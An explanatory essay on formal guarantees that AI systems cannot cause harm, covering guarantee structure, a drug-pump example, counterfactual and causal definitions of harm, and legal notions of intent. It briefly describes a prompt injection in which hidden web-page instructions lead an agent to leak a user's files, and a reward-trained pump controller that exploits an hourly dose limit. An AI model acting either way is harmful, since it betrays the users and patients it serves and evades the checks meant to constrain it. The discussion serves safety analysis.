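# Formal guarantees that AI systems cannot cause harm, intended or unintended

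## What a guarantee against harm has to state

A formal guarantee of safety is a justified claim that a named system meets a precise specification of acceptable behaviour, under stated assumptions, with a stated probability and for a stated time. Regulators already demand something close to this from the makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Some researchers want a similar demonstration that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will not harm people, whether through a fault, as a side effect of its work, or because somebody uses it as a weapon. Whether anyone can provide one depends first on what it has to establish.

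### The general form

Written out in full, a guarantee has this shape:

*For every environment in a class M, the probability that system S violates specification F within time T is at most e.*

The sentence "this AI cannot cause harm" does not specify any of the five letters. "This AI" might mean a trained model, or the model together with its filters, its tools and the staff who monitor it. A claim about one version also no longer applies once the developer releases the next. "Harm" needs to be replaced with a specification that defines exactly which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. "Cannot" suggests that e is zero in all circumstances and for all time, a stronger claim than aviation engineers make for an airliner.

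The words "for every environment" make the guarantee a worst-case claim. The bound e has to hold in the least favourable environment in the class, even if a malicious user has arranged it. The guarantee does not cover environments outside the class. People are the hardest part of an environment to describe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a general framework for such guarantees, suggests a way to avoid predicting what people will do. The description of the environment can list a set of things a person might do, and the check then has to succeed for each of them.

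The length of time a guarantee covers matters because small errors accumulate. Suppose engineers have proved a system safe against a model of its surroundings, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that after n steps the proof supports a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 99 per cent after ten steps and about 37 per cent after a thousand, and it falls towards zero as n grows. A permanent guarantee would need an error probability that is zero or shrinks fast enough over time.

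### A pump with a dose limit

The letters can be filled in for a patient-controlled analgesia pump, a machine far simpler than a language model. The pump delivers a pain-relief drug at a steady rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much of the drug slows the patient's breathing and can kill. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates these pumps, and its *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* describes a project to develop generic safety models for them. *Toward the model based development of a GPCA reference implementation* lists overinfusion among the hazards. One of its causes is too many bolus requests, and the remedies are an alarm, a log entry and flow sensors.

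A sample prescription in *Formal Dependability Analysis for Real Time Medical Devices* sets a continuous rate of 50 micrograms a minute, a bolus of 10 micrograms and a lockout of 15 minutes, during which the pump ignores further requests. The continuous flow delivers 3,000 micrograms an hour, and at most five boluses, counting one at each end of the hour, add another 50. An engineer could therefore write the following guarantee, with an illustrative time and probability. S is a pump of a named model with a named version of its software. F is the rule that it delivers no more than 3.05 milligrams in any hour. M contains every pattern of button presses, provided that the vial holds 10 milligrams per millilitre and the staff have entered the prescription above. T is a treatment of 72 hours, and e is one in a million, to allow for a broken clock or valve. M includes a visitor repeatedly pressing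 the button, which would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overdose, but it excludes a nurse entering a lethal prescription.

The proviso about the vial matters because the software controls a motor that moves at most 0.305 millilitres of fluid an hour, not the milligrams of drug in that fluid. If somebody loads a vial of twice the strength, the same movement delivers up to 6.1 milligrams. To make claims about the drug, let alone the patient's breathing, an engineer needs a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs change the world around it. *Formal Dependability Analysis for Real Time Medical Devices* pairs a model of the pump with a pharmacokinetic model, which describes how a drug moves through the body, and distinguishes the intended prescription from the actual infusion.

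A guarantee also needs a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a system meets its specification and gives evidence that others can check. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, a group at the University of Pennsylvania translated the FDA's reference model of a generic pump into timed automata, which are networks of states and transitions with clocks attached. The tool UPPAAL can search such a network for any path that breaks a requirement, such as the rule that the pump must not give a normal bolus while its alarm is on. Even for a device with one button and one drug, the group could formalise and verify only 20 of the generic pump's 97 safety requirements in that model.

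A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to get alone, because a verifier that rejects every pump is sound and one that approves every pump is complete. Soundness matters more where lives are at stake, since an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous pump, while an incomplete one can make engineers redesign a pump that was already safe. But soundness is relative to the world model. The double-strength vial took the pump outside the class M, so the failure does not show that the verifier was unsound.

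None of this shows that 3.05 milligrams an hour is the right limit. A frail patient might stop breathing on less, and the pump would still have met its specification. Engineers call checking a system against its specification *verification*, and checking that the specification is right *validation*. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the systems of large airplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration expects manufacturers to validate that the requirements are complete and correct and to verify that the design meets them. A proof can only do the verification, because it takes F as given. The evidence that a dose limit is right comes from pharmacology and from patients.

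### Proof, bound and estimate

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish guarantees by strength. The strongest is a proof with a yes-or-no answer. For the pump, it might show that no sequence of button presses, however long, produces two boluses within 15 minutes. The probability of failure is then zero in the model.

An engineer cannot guarantee that a part that wears out will never fail, but may offer a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning a number that the true probability does not exceed. If the true risk is one in ten million, a bound of one in a million is loose but still correct. Suppose that an overdose requires both a software lockout and a separate flow sensor to fail, that each fails in at most one treatment in a thousand, and that the failures are independent. The risk of both failing is then at most one in a million. If the failures may not be independent, the argument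 supports a bound of only one in a thousand, because a single cause, such as a power surge, could disable both. Similarly, the FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

The weakest kind of guarantee is an estimate that becomes correct only in the limit of computation. For example, a program might simulate random treatments, count the overdoses and keep refining its estimate of the risk. If it ran for ever, the estimate would converge on the true risk, but at any given moment it may be too low. If a flaw shows up in one simulated treatment in 100,000, a run of 10,000 will miss it about nine times in ten, and the program will report a risk of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such estimates where nobody can find a proof or formally define the bad behaviour. They call a guarantee strong only if the method at least supplies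 a formula for how much remains unchecked when the computation stops. That seems right, because a user has to make a decision before the estimate has fully converged, and she needs to know how far off it could be at that point.

### From Asimov's First Law to a planner

People wanted machines that cannot do harm before machines could do much. In the short story "Runaround" (1942), the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders and the Third to protect itself, with each giving way to the laws above it. The laws rank these three aims without specifying any of them, and in the story obedience and self-preservation conflict. As The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* recounts,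 a robot sent for selenium retreats from a toxic gas, turns back to carry out its order, and retreats again. It goes round in circles until its human companions put themselves in danger, which brings the First Law into play.

Half a century later, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to supply the missing specification in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. They worked with planners, which are programs that take a description of the world, a list of actions with their effects, and a goal, then search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They worried that a planner might reach its goal in a harmful way. For example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent might delete irreplaceable files. They considered giving the agent a numerical measure of how good each state of the world is, but the planner might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best.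 Requiring it to prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless looked computationally intractable. They settled for two narrow constraints instead.

The first, *dont-disturb*, takes a logical condition and forbids the agent to make it false at any point in the plan. Formally, if an instance of the condition holds in the initial state W₀, it must hold in every later state W₁ to Wₙ. For example, the condition might be that a file is on a backup tape or still exists on the disk. Suppose the planner tries to add the deletion of a file named paper.tex. It compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint and finds that the deletion would violate it if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner can then add a step that copies the file to tape, or it can replace the deletion with another action. If deleting valuable files is the only way to free the space, the agent must disobey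 the order. Violations that existed before the agent started do not count against it, so an agent that changes nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, and therefore no two of them can contradict each other.

The other constraint, *restore*, is weaker because it concerns only the final state. The agent may change things along the way if it undoes the changes afterwards. For example, an agent that has to search old mail may uncompress the files, provided that it compresses them again. The user's goal takes priority over this constraint, so a file stays uncompressed if the goal requires it. Weld and Etzioni also concede that their cleanup procedure can fail. The planner finds a way to reach the goal before it considers cleanup, so it may choose an action with effects it can't undo, even when another action would have avoided this.

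Their planner also shows that ensuring soundness can mean giving up completeness. When an action's effect contains variables that the planner has not yet filled in, the test for collisions may be too cautious. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss other safe plans. The authors accepted this, believing that avoiding it would take exponential time in the worst case.

The dont-disturb guarantee is exact but very narrow. In terms of the general form, e is zero and T is the length of the plan, but M contains only worlds in which the agent has complete and correct information, nobody else changes anything, and every action has a fully predictable effect. M therefore excludes a world in which a colleague wipes the backup tape. F covers only the conditions that somebody thought to write down, and a list of protected files is far from a formal definition of harm. The second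 half of Asimov's law, the duty to prevent harm, fared even worse. Weld and Etzioni feared that in a complicated world, an agent with this duty might neglect useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could avert.

### One in a billion

Aviation has the most developed practice of specifying what such a guarantee must state, and it allows a small probability of catastrophe. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. At that limit, if the whole fleet of a type of airplane flies 100 million hours, each condition has a one in ten chance of ever occurring. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it generally does not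 accept a quantitative analysis alone, because the inputs are uncertain. The demonstration of compliance assumes that the manufacturer builds the airplane to the approved design and that the airline flies and maintains it by approved procedures. The analysis includes external events such as lightning and birds but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, so the one-in-a-billion figure applies only to unintended failures.

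Nobody can yet state such a figure for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. They hope for quantitative bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but judge that the methods are not yet common or practical for frontier systems. They think that quantitative verification, with current models and techniques, cannot give strong assurance about how such a system will behave.

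Better provers would solve only part of the problem, because the specification F is unsettled. Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but whether an answer is harmful can depend on how it is used. The same laboratory protocol can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. A user can also divide a harmful task into steps that are each harmless on their own, and a specification that judges one answer at a time would approve every step.

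## Definitions of harm that can be checked formally

A verifier can check a system against a rule such as "do no harm" only if harm is defined in terms that a machine can compute. Philosophers most often discuss the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. On this account, a surgeon harms a patient by mistakenly amputating a healthy leg, but not by amputating a gangrenous leg when the infection would otherwise have killed her.

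The account compares the actual world with one that nobody observes, so a machine can apply it only with a *causal model*, a set of variables joined by equations. Some variables stand for background conditions set outside the model, such as whether a patient has an allergy. Each of the others has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. To represent an intervention, a modeller deletes the equation for one variable and assigns it a fixed value. Suppose a patient took a drug and died. To work out what would have happened without the drug, the machine uses her death to narrow down her background conditions, sets the drug variable to "not given", and solves the equations again, keeping the background unchanged because the question is about this patient rather than the average one.

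### Two treatments with equal recovery rates

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a number. Their measure compares an action a with a *default action* ā, such as giving no treatment. If a led to outcome y in context x, its harm is

*h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}*

Here Y(ā) is the outcome the default would have produced, the sum runs over its possible values y′, and the utility U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The maximum discards cases in which the default would have left that person no better off. Before anyone acts, the expected harm is the average of h over the outcomes that action a might produce. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

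In their example, a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, so maximising recovery does not favour either. But treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. If the allergy is independent of the ability to fight off the disease, these patients are half of those it kills, so its expected harm is 0.1.

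Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments gain 0.3, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any harm that an equal benefit offsets. Richens and colleagues propose maximising the expected value of U − λh instead, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

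### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Giving a death after treatment 2 a worse score than a death after treatment 1 gets the same result for this disease without counterfactuals, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works everywhere. They call an objective *factual* if it scores only the context, the action and the outcome that actually occurred. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For every factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which maximising the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the developer then retrains the agent. The theorem assumes that there is a default action and at least two others, and that the person cares about the outcome, not only about which action the agent takes.

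The two treatments illustrate why. Suppose that in one world, all the patients who die after treatment 1 would have recovered untreated, while all those who die after treatment 2 would have died anyway. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0.2 and treatment 2 of zero. In a second world, the reverse is true. The recovery rates are the same in both worlds, so a factual objective has to rank the treatments the same way in both. An agent that must choose between them will therefore choose the more harmful one in at least one world, unless the objective ranks them equally and the agent happens to choose correctly both times.

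Penalising risk does not help. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximises the average return minus some multiple of the variance never makes the trade. It enlarges the investment if the multiple is small, and cancels it if the multiple is large, because it treats losses the market would have caused anyway as if it had caused them. An assistant with enough aversion to harm makes the trade.

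The theorem shows that a harmful change exists but does not show that one is likely. An agent with the harm penalty also still depends on a world model, and Richens and colleagues concede that a harm-averse agent with a wrong model can do harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to an AI system's own internal model, and an act that is harmless in that model can still cause harm in the world.

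### Actual causes and a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition based on *actual causation*, the relation between an event that happened and another event that it brought about. The simplest test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the effect would not have happened without it. The paper uses a more permissive test by Halpern, which allows the modeller to hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the action. If the outcome then changes, the action was a cause.

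Under their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold. First, the outcome is worse for her than a *default utility*, a level of well-being used as the standard for the situation. Second, the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, switching to the alternative would not have made things worse for her.

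The same authors' *Quantifying Harm* (2022) turns this into an amount. If d is the default utility, o the actual outcome and o′ the better outcome in the contrast, the harm is

*max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))*

with the largest value taken over all the alternatives. The amount never exceeds the shortfall from the default, so a waiter who gets a normal tip has suffered no harm from a customer who could have left a fortune.

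Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default for both treatments. Treatment 2 then harms 20 per cent of patients, because it causes the death of everyone who dies under it, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because four-fifths of the 20 per cent who die under it would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 1 is less harmful under both definitions, but only Beckers and colleagues' definition counts it as harming anyone. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful to them.

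Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. On their own method and the same assumptions, she would harm 46 per cent of her patients. The objection has less force against an agent that maximises U − λh, since leaving everyone untreated has a utility of only 0.5. But treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so if it is the only treatment available and λ is above 3, the agent will prefer to treat nobody. Richens and colleagues try much higher values of λ, 10 and 100, in a drug example. A specification that only caps harm gives no weight to benefits, so a system that does nothing would satisfy it, just as an idle agent satisfies every dont-disturb constraint of Weld and Etzioni.

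### Hard cases

The simple counterfactual account of harm gives an unexpected verdict in cases of *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him had he been alive, so on the simple counterfactual account the heart attack did him no harm. Under actual causation, the heart attack caused his death, as expected, because he lives if the modeller removes the heart attack and holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. A more realistic case of preemption is a military drone bombing a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

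Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by measuring harm along selected causal paths. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's theft counts as a direct harm once they block the path by which it prevents Eve's. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to select the paths can choose them to get a preferred verdict. Richens and colleagues reply that the paths are part of the question, as they are when statisticians separate the direct effect of a drug from the effect of other care.

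Failing to help raises a different difficulty. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple account implies that Batman harmed him. Both definitions avoid this result through the default, because Robin had no claim to the clubs. If Robin were a caddy who received new clubs every season, the default would change, and keeping the clubs would count as harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A diner who leaves none arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the causal structure is identical.

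A definition of harm based on actual causation can also imply harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who watches a soldier drown. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so on this definition the officer harmed the soldier. This is hard to accept, because the officer could not have saved him.

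In the last kind of case, a small harm prevents a larger one. A self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, needs up to ten to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0.5 to hitting the fence, 0 to the collision and 1 to escaping uninjured. Steering into the fence left Bob better off than doing nothing would have, so its counterfactual harm is zero. On the rival definition, with no injury as the default, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob is right that he could have swerved, the car strictly harmed him.

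Richens and colleagues add two cases whose causal models are the same apart from their labels, so no formula can distinguish them from the equations alone. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, a bystander shoots Bob dead to spare him death by torture. It seems natural to say that the thief harmed Bob, but much less natural to say that the bystander did. Richens and colleagues count the direct harm for the thief and the total harm for the bystander. Part of the difference may be what each intended, which the equations don't include.

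### Objections

One objection is that choosing the default is a moral judgement, even though the definition looks like a calculation. Beckers and colleagues accept this and regard it as a strength. Suppose a program that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved, while the hospital compares it with what was possible under its policy of using the program. The definition shows that they disagree about the default, but it doesn't settle which default is right. That is a reasonable answer for a court, but in a guarantee, whoever picks the default decides part of what the specification forbids, so the default has to be public and open to challenge.

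*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from rewards over many steps, defines a *harm rate* as the share of people who do worse under an action than under an alternative that is worse on average. With three or more options, such comparisons can run in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments of which B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Counting people makes it easy to construct a circle. Suppose that treatment X gives three equal groups of patients 3, 1 and 2 extra years of life, Y gives them 2, 3 and 1, and Z gives them 1, 2 and 3. Two thirds of patients do worse on Y than on X, two thirds on Z than on Y, and two thirds on X than on Z. Weighing each loss by its size breaks this circle, since every treatment gives two years on average.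 Sawant and Stensrud recommend a definition based on expected utility, which always yields a consistent ranking.

A more serious obstacle is getting the data, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even a randomised trial cannot reveal the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions. The same holds for harm. In a trial of either treatment in the example, 50 per cent of untreated and 80 per cent of treated patients would recover. Those figures are compatible with any harm rate from zero to 20 per cent, so the trials alone could not show the difference between the treatments that the measure was meant to capture.

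Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in place of the unknown harm, which makes an agent err on the side of caution. But here the bound is 20 per cent for both treatments, so the agent is again indifferent between them. Knowledge of individual patients can narrow the range, and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that sorting them into at most four groups is enough to reach the tightest bounds. Biological evidence that treatment 1 cannot make anyone worse can also help. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) instead restricts the objective to a sum of separate penalties, one for each possible outcome, which removes the need to know how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related. But when there are only two options, every such objective is equivalent to an ordinary one without counterfactuals, so it cannot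 express a special aversion to harm.

Even when the model is known, harm can be difficult to compute and to aggregate across people. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is intractable in general, with a running time that probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical models to be small, but Richens and colleagues doubt it because even a drug dose can take a continuous range of values. Aggregation is difficult because a simple sum ignores how harm is distributed. Two policies might each harm 1,000 people in 100,000, and the sum would treat them as equal even if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. Beckers and colleagues propose an extra penalty when the average harm to a listed group exceeds the general average by a set amount, which requires somebody to list the groups.

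Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants philosophers to replace it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues reply that causal models resolve the examples that led him to this view, and that lawmakers need the word, which appears more than 25 times in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act. Both sides have a point, because the formal definitions make disagreements precise, but anyone who uses them has to supply a default, a utility and a causal model that the data may not determine.

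### Measurable hazards

Engineers were largely following Bradley's advice long before he gave it. They forbid a measurable hazard, such as a collision, an excessive dose or a high temperature, and prove that the machine avoids it. They rarely try to prove that it does no harm. The pump's limit of 3.05 milligrams an hour is one such rule. A sensor can measure the hazard, and nobody has to choose a default action. The verifier can also examine one run at a time, whereas a counterfactual definition requires it to compare two runs with the same background conditions.

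What the engineer gives up is a direct claim about harm. Elementary probability gives the connection:

*P(harm) ≤ P(hazard) + P(harm without the hazard)*

A proof about the pump can bound the probability of the hazard, but bounding the risk that remains within the limit requires medical evidence. If a sturdy patient could safely exceed the limit, it is stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

The probability of harm without the hazard also depends on how the machine behaves within the limit. An ordinary pump delivers 0.05 milligrams a minute, with a few small extra doses. Suppose a manufacturer replaces its fixed program with a learning controller, rewards it for fast pain relief, and keeps the hourly limit of 3.05 milligrams. The controller could deliver all of it in the first minute of each hour, at 61 times the steady rate. This could kill the patient even though the controller meets the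 specification and the proof is still valid. The manufacturer can add a limit per minute, but the controller would still be rewarded for any dosing pattern that relieves pain faster within both limits, including harmful ones.

This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The hourly dose was a good sign of safety among pumps that nobody had optimised against it. Suppose that one in a thousand of the schedules within the limit is dangerous, and that the dangerous ones relieve pain fastest. Picking a permitted schedule at random will give a dangerous one once in a thousand times, but an optimiser that picks the fastest will choose a dangerous one every time. Safety records from ordinary pumps would therefore be little evidence of the optimised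 pump's safety.

Like a limit, an objective can fail to track harm. Richens and colleagues studied the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose that gives the greatest average reduction in symptoms is 19.3 milligrams a day, and a harm aversion of λ = 100 lowers it to 17.3. They found that a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the average effect, and they call the result of ignoring this trade-off an example of Goodhart's law. Near its peak, the curve of average benefit is almost flat while the curve of harm is still rising steeply, so the last small gains in average benefit add the most harm. In this model, a system told to find the lowest dose that achieves 98 per cent of the best average effect would do about a tenth of the harm of one told to maximise the average effect.

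## Harm that is intended, foreseen or accidental

None of the definitions of harm so far depends on anyone's intentions. A patient who dies of an overdose suffers the same harm whether a valve stuck or a nurse deliberately entered a lethal prescription. But judges and moral philosophers treat the two deaths very differently, and a guarantee against "intended" harm is ambiguous until someone defines intention and specifies whose intention matters.

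*Intended harm* is harm that somebody, or the system itself, aims at, as an end or as a means. *Foreseen harm* is harm that the agent expects but does not aim at. *Accidental harm* is harm that the agent neither aims at nor foresees. Foreseen and accidental harm together make up *unintended harm*. A single act can cause all three kinds of harm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to defraud the insurer, and he foresees the loss of the car. If somebody is asleep in the garage without his knowledge and dies in the fire, that death is accidental.

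### Whose intention

The developer, the user, an outsider or the system itself might intend the harm. A developer might write a trading program that places orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, to mislead other traders about demand. A user might ask a chatbot for letters that will persuade pensioners to hand over their savings. This is *misuse*, the use of a system by a person who intends harm. An outsider might hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it for a user sends the outsider the user's private files. A recommendation program that maximises viewing time might learn to show people addictive videos, although the developer never asked for addiction. Sometimes nobody intends the harm, as when a drug pump's valve sticks and the patient receives an overdose.

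*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) mainly covers cases like the recommendation program. An owner who uses a program to commit a crime is guilty, as with any other tool. But if a program has learned by itself to do something that would be a crime for a person, there may be nobody to convict. The Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project, was a program that bought objects at random on hidden online markets, including some Ecstasy tablets. The prosecutor considered charges but dropped them once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs.

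In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore court considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. One side argued that the trades were void because the other had known the price was a mistake. A deterministic program has no knowledge of its own, so the court examined what the programmer had known when he wrote it. That approach helps little with a system that learns its behaviour after the programmer has finished.

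One party may also intend a harm that another only foresees. A company that releases a chatbot may expect a few users in every million to use it for fraud. The fraudsters intend the losses and the company foresees them, while the chatbot may be unable to tell a fraudster's letter from an honest one. A specification that forbids intended harm therefore has to name the party whose intent counts. If it names only the developer, it doesn't cover misuse.

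### Means and side effects

The *doctrine of double effect* is an old ethical principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, break it into conditions. The action must not be forbidden in itself, and its net benefit must exceed some threshold. The agent must intend the good effects and none of the bad ones, and must not use a bad effect as a means to a good one. They add the condition that the agent would rather not have been in the situation.

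Two trolley cases show the distinction the doctrine draws. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get off the track. In the first, an agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push one person in front of the trolley, which will kill him and stop it. An act utilitarian, who judges an action only by its total utility, would treat the cases alike because one person dies and two survive in both. The doctrine permits switching but forbids pushing. The death on the side track is a side effect, since switching would save the two people even if that track were empty, whereas pushing saves them only because the person's body stops the trolley.

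In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), participants rated avoidable harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end than when it was a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now old language models, showed the same broad pattern. But the two models' ratings of intention correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.63 for permissibility, so asking a model whether an act was intended does not look like a reliable way to classify harm.

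### Grades of fault in law

Lawyers use a finer scale. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, has four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a nurse causes a fatal overdose from a pump. She acts with purpose if killing the patient is her "conscious object", and with knowledge if she only wants to quiet the patient but is "practically certain" that the dose will kill. She is reckless if she switches off the alarm to get some rest, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She is negligent if she fails to check the strength of the vial and is unaware of a risk she should have noticed. *Strict liability* requires proof of harm but not of fault, so a manufacturer would be liable for a stuck valve however carefully it had made the pump.

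Purpose corresponds to intended harm, and knowledge to foreseen harm. Recklessness lies between foreseen and accidental harm, because the agent is aware of a risk but doesn't expect the harm to happen. Ashton points out that a risk may be tolerable when one person takes it once but intolerable when a machine takes it thousands of times.

The legal meaning of "intended" can also be wider than the philosophical one. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but an English jury may still find that he intended their deaths, because he knew they were virtually certain if the bomb exploded. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, and they call aiming at a result *direct intent*. Oblique intent has limits. A father who throws his child from a burning house may know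 that the fall will cause serious injury, but one legal scholar argues that he does not intend it if his purpose is to save the child from injury. Ashton thinks that oblique intent matters most for algorithms, since a program that pursues a single goal without common sense is more likely to do harm as a side effect than to aim at it.

A rule that depends on intention can be hard to enforce against a machine. Placing an order and cancelling it is often legal, and it becomes the offence of *spoofing* only if the trader intended from the start to cancel and to mislead the market. If the trader is a program and the law does not recognise intentions in programs, a prosecutor may be unable to prove an offence. The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem in its ban on manipulation. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective" or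 the "effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Although the text describes the manipulative techniques as purposeful, the effect is enough, so a regulator need not prove that anyone intended the distortion. She needs evidence of how people behaved and how they would have behaved without the techniques, which is a causal question like those in the definitions of harm.

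### Intention as a counterfactual

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention with the same causal models that Beckers and colleagues use for harm. They add a probability for each way the world might be, according to the agent, and a utility function that the agent maximises. The basic idea is that an agent who does something in order to bring about a result would have no reason to do it if the result were going to happen anyway. Formally, an agent who performs action *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if, for some alternative action *a′*,

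*E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, with O fixed at its values under a)]*

and no smaller set has this property. A variable also counts as intended if it belongs to such a minimal set. This handles an agent with two motives. Suppose that Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would plant it even if Rufus were going to die anyway, so Rufus's death fails the test by itself, but the pair of deaths passes.

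*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies this definition to the bomb on the aircraft. Suppose the owner gets a utility of 100 from the insurance payout, 1 from going shopping instead of planting the bomb, and a negative amount *k* from the passengers' deaths. Planting a bomb that is certain to work yields 100 + *k*. If the payout were going to arrive anyway, shopping would yield 101, so the owner intends the payout. If the aircraft were going to explode anyway, the payout and the deaths would both follow and shopping would yield 101 + *k*, so he also intends the explosion, as a means. But if the passengers were going to die anyway with no payout, shopping would yield only 1 + *k* and he would still prefer to plant the bomb, so on this definition he does not intend their deaths.

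Ashton's own definition leads to a different conclusion. An agent who intends one result also obliquely intends a side effect if the probability of the side effect exceeds some threshold, given either the action alone or the action and the intended result. The deaths are certain if the bomb explodes, so the owner obliquely intends them. The second condition matters if the bomb is unreliable. A bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding probably won't kill anyone, but if the owner gets his payout, the passengers are certainly dead. The definition doesn't use the owner's utility for the deaths, so insisting that he regrets them doesn't change the conclusion.

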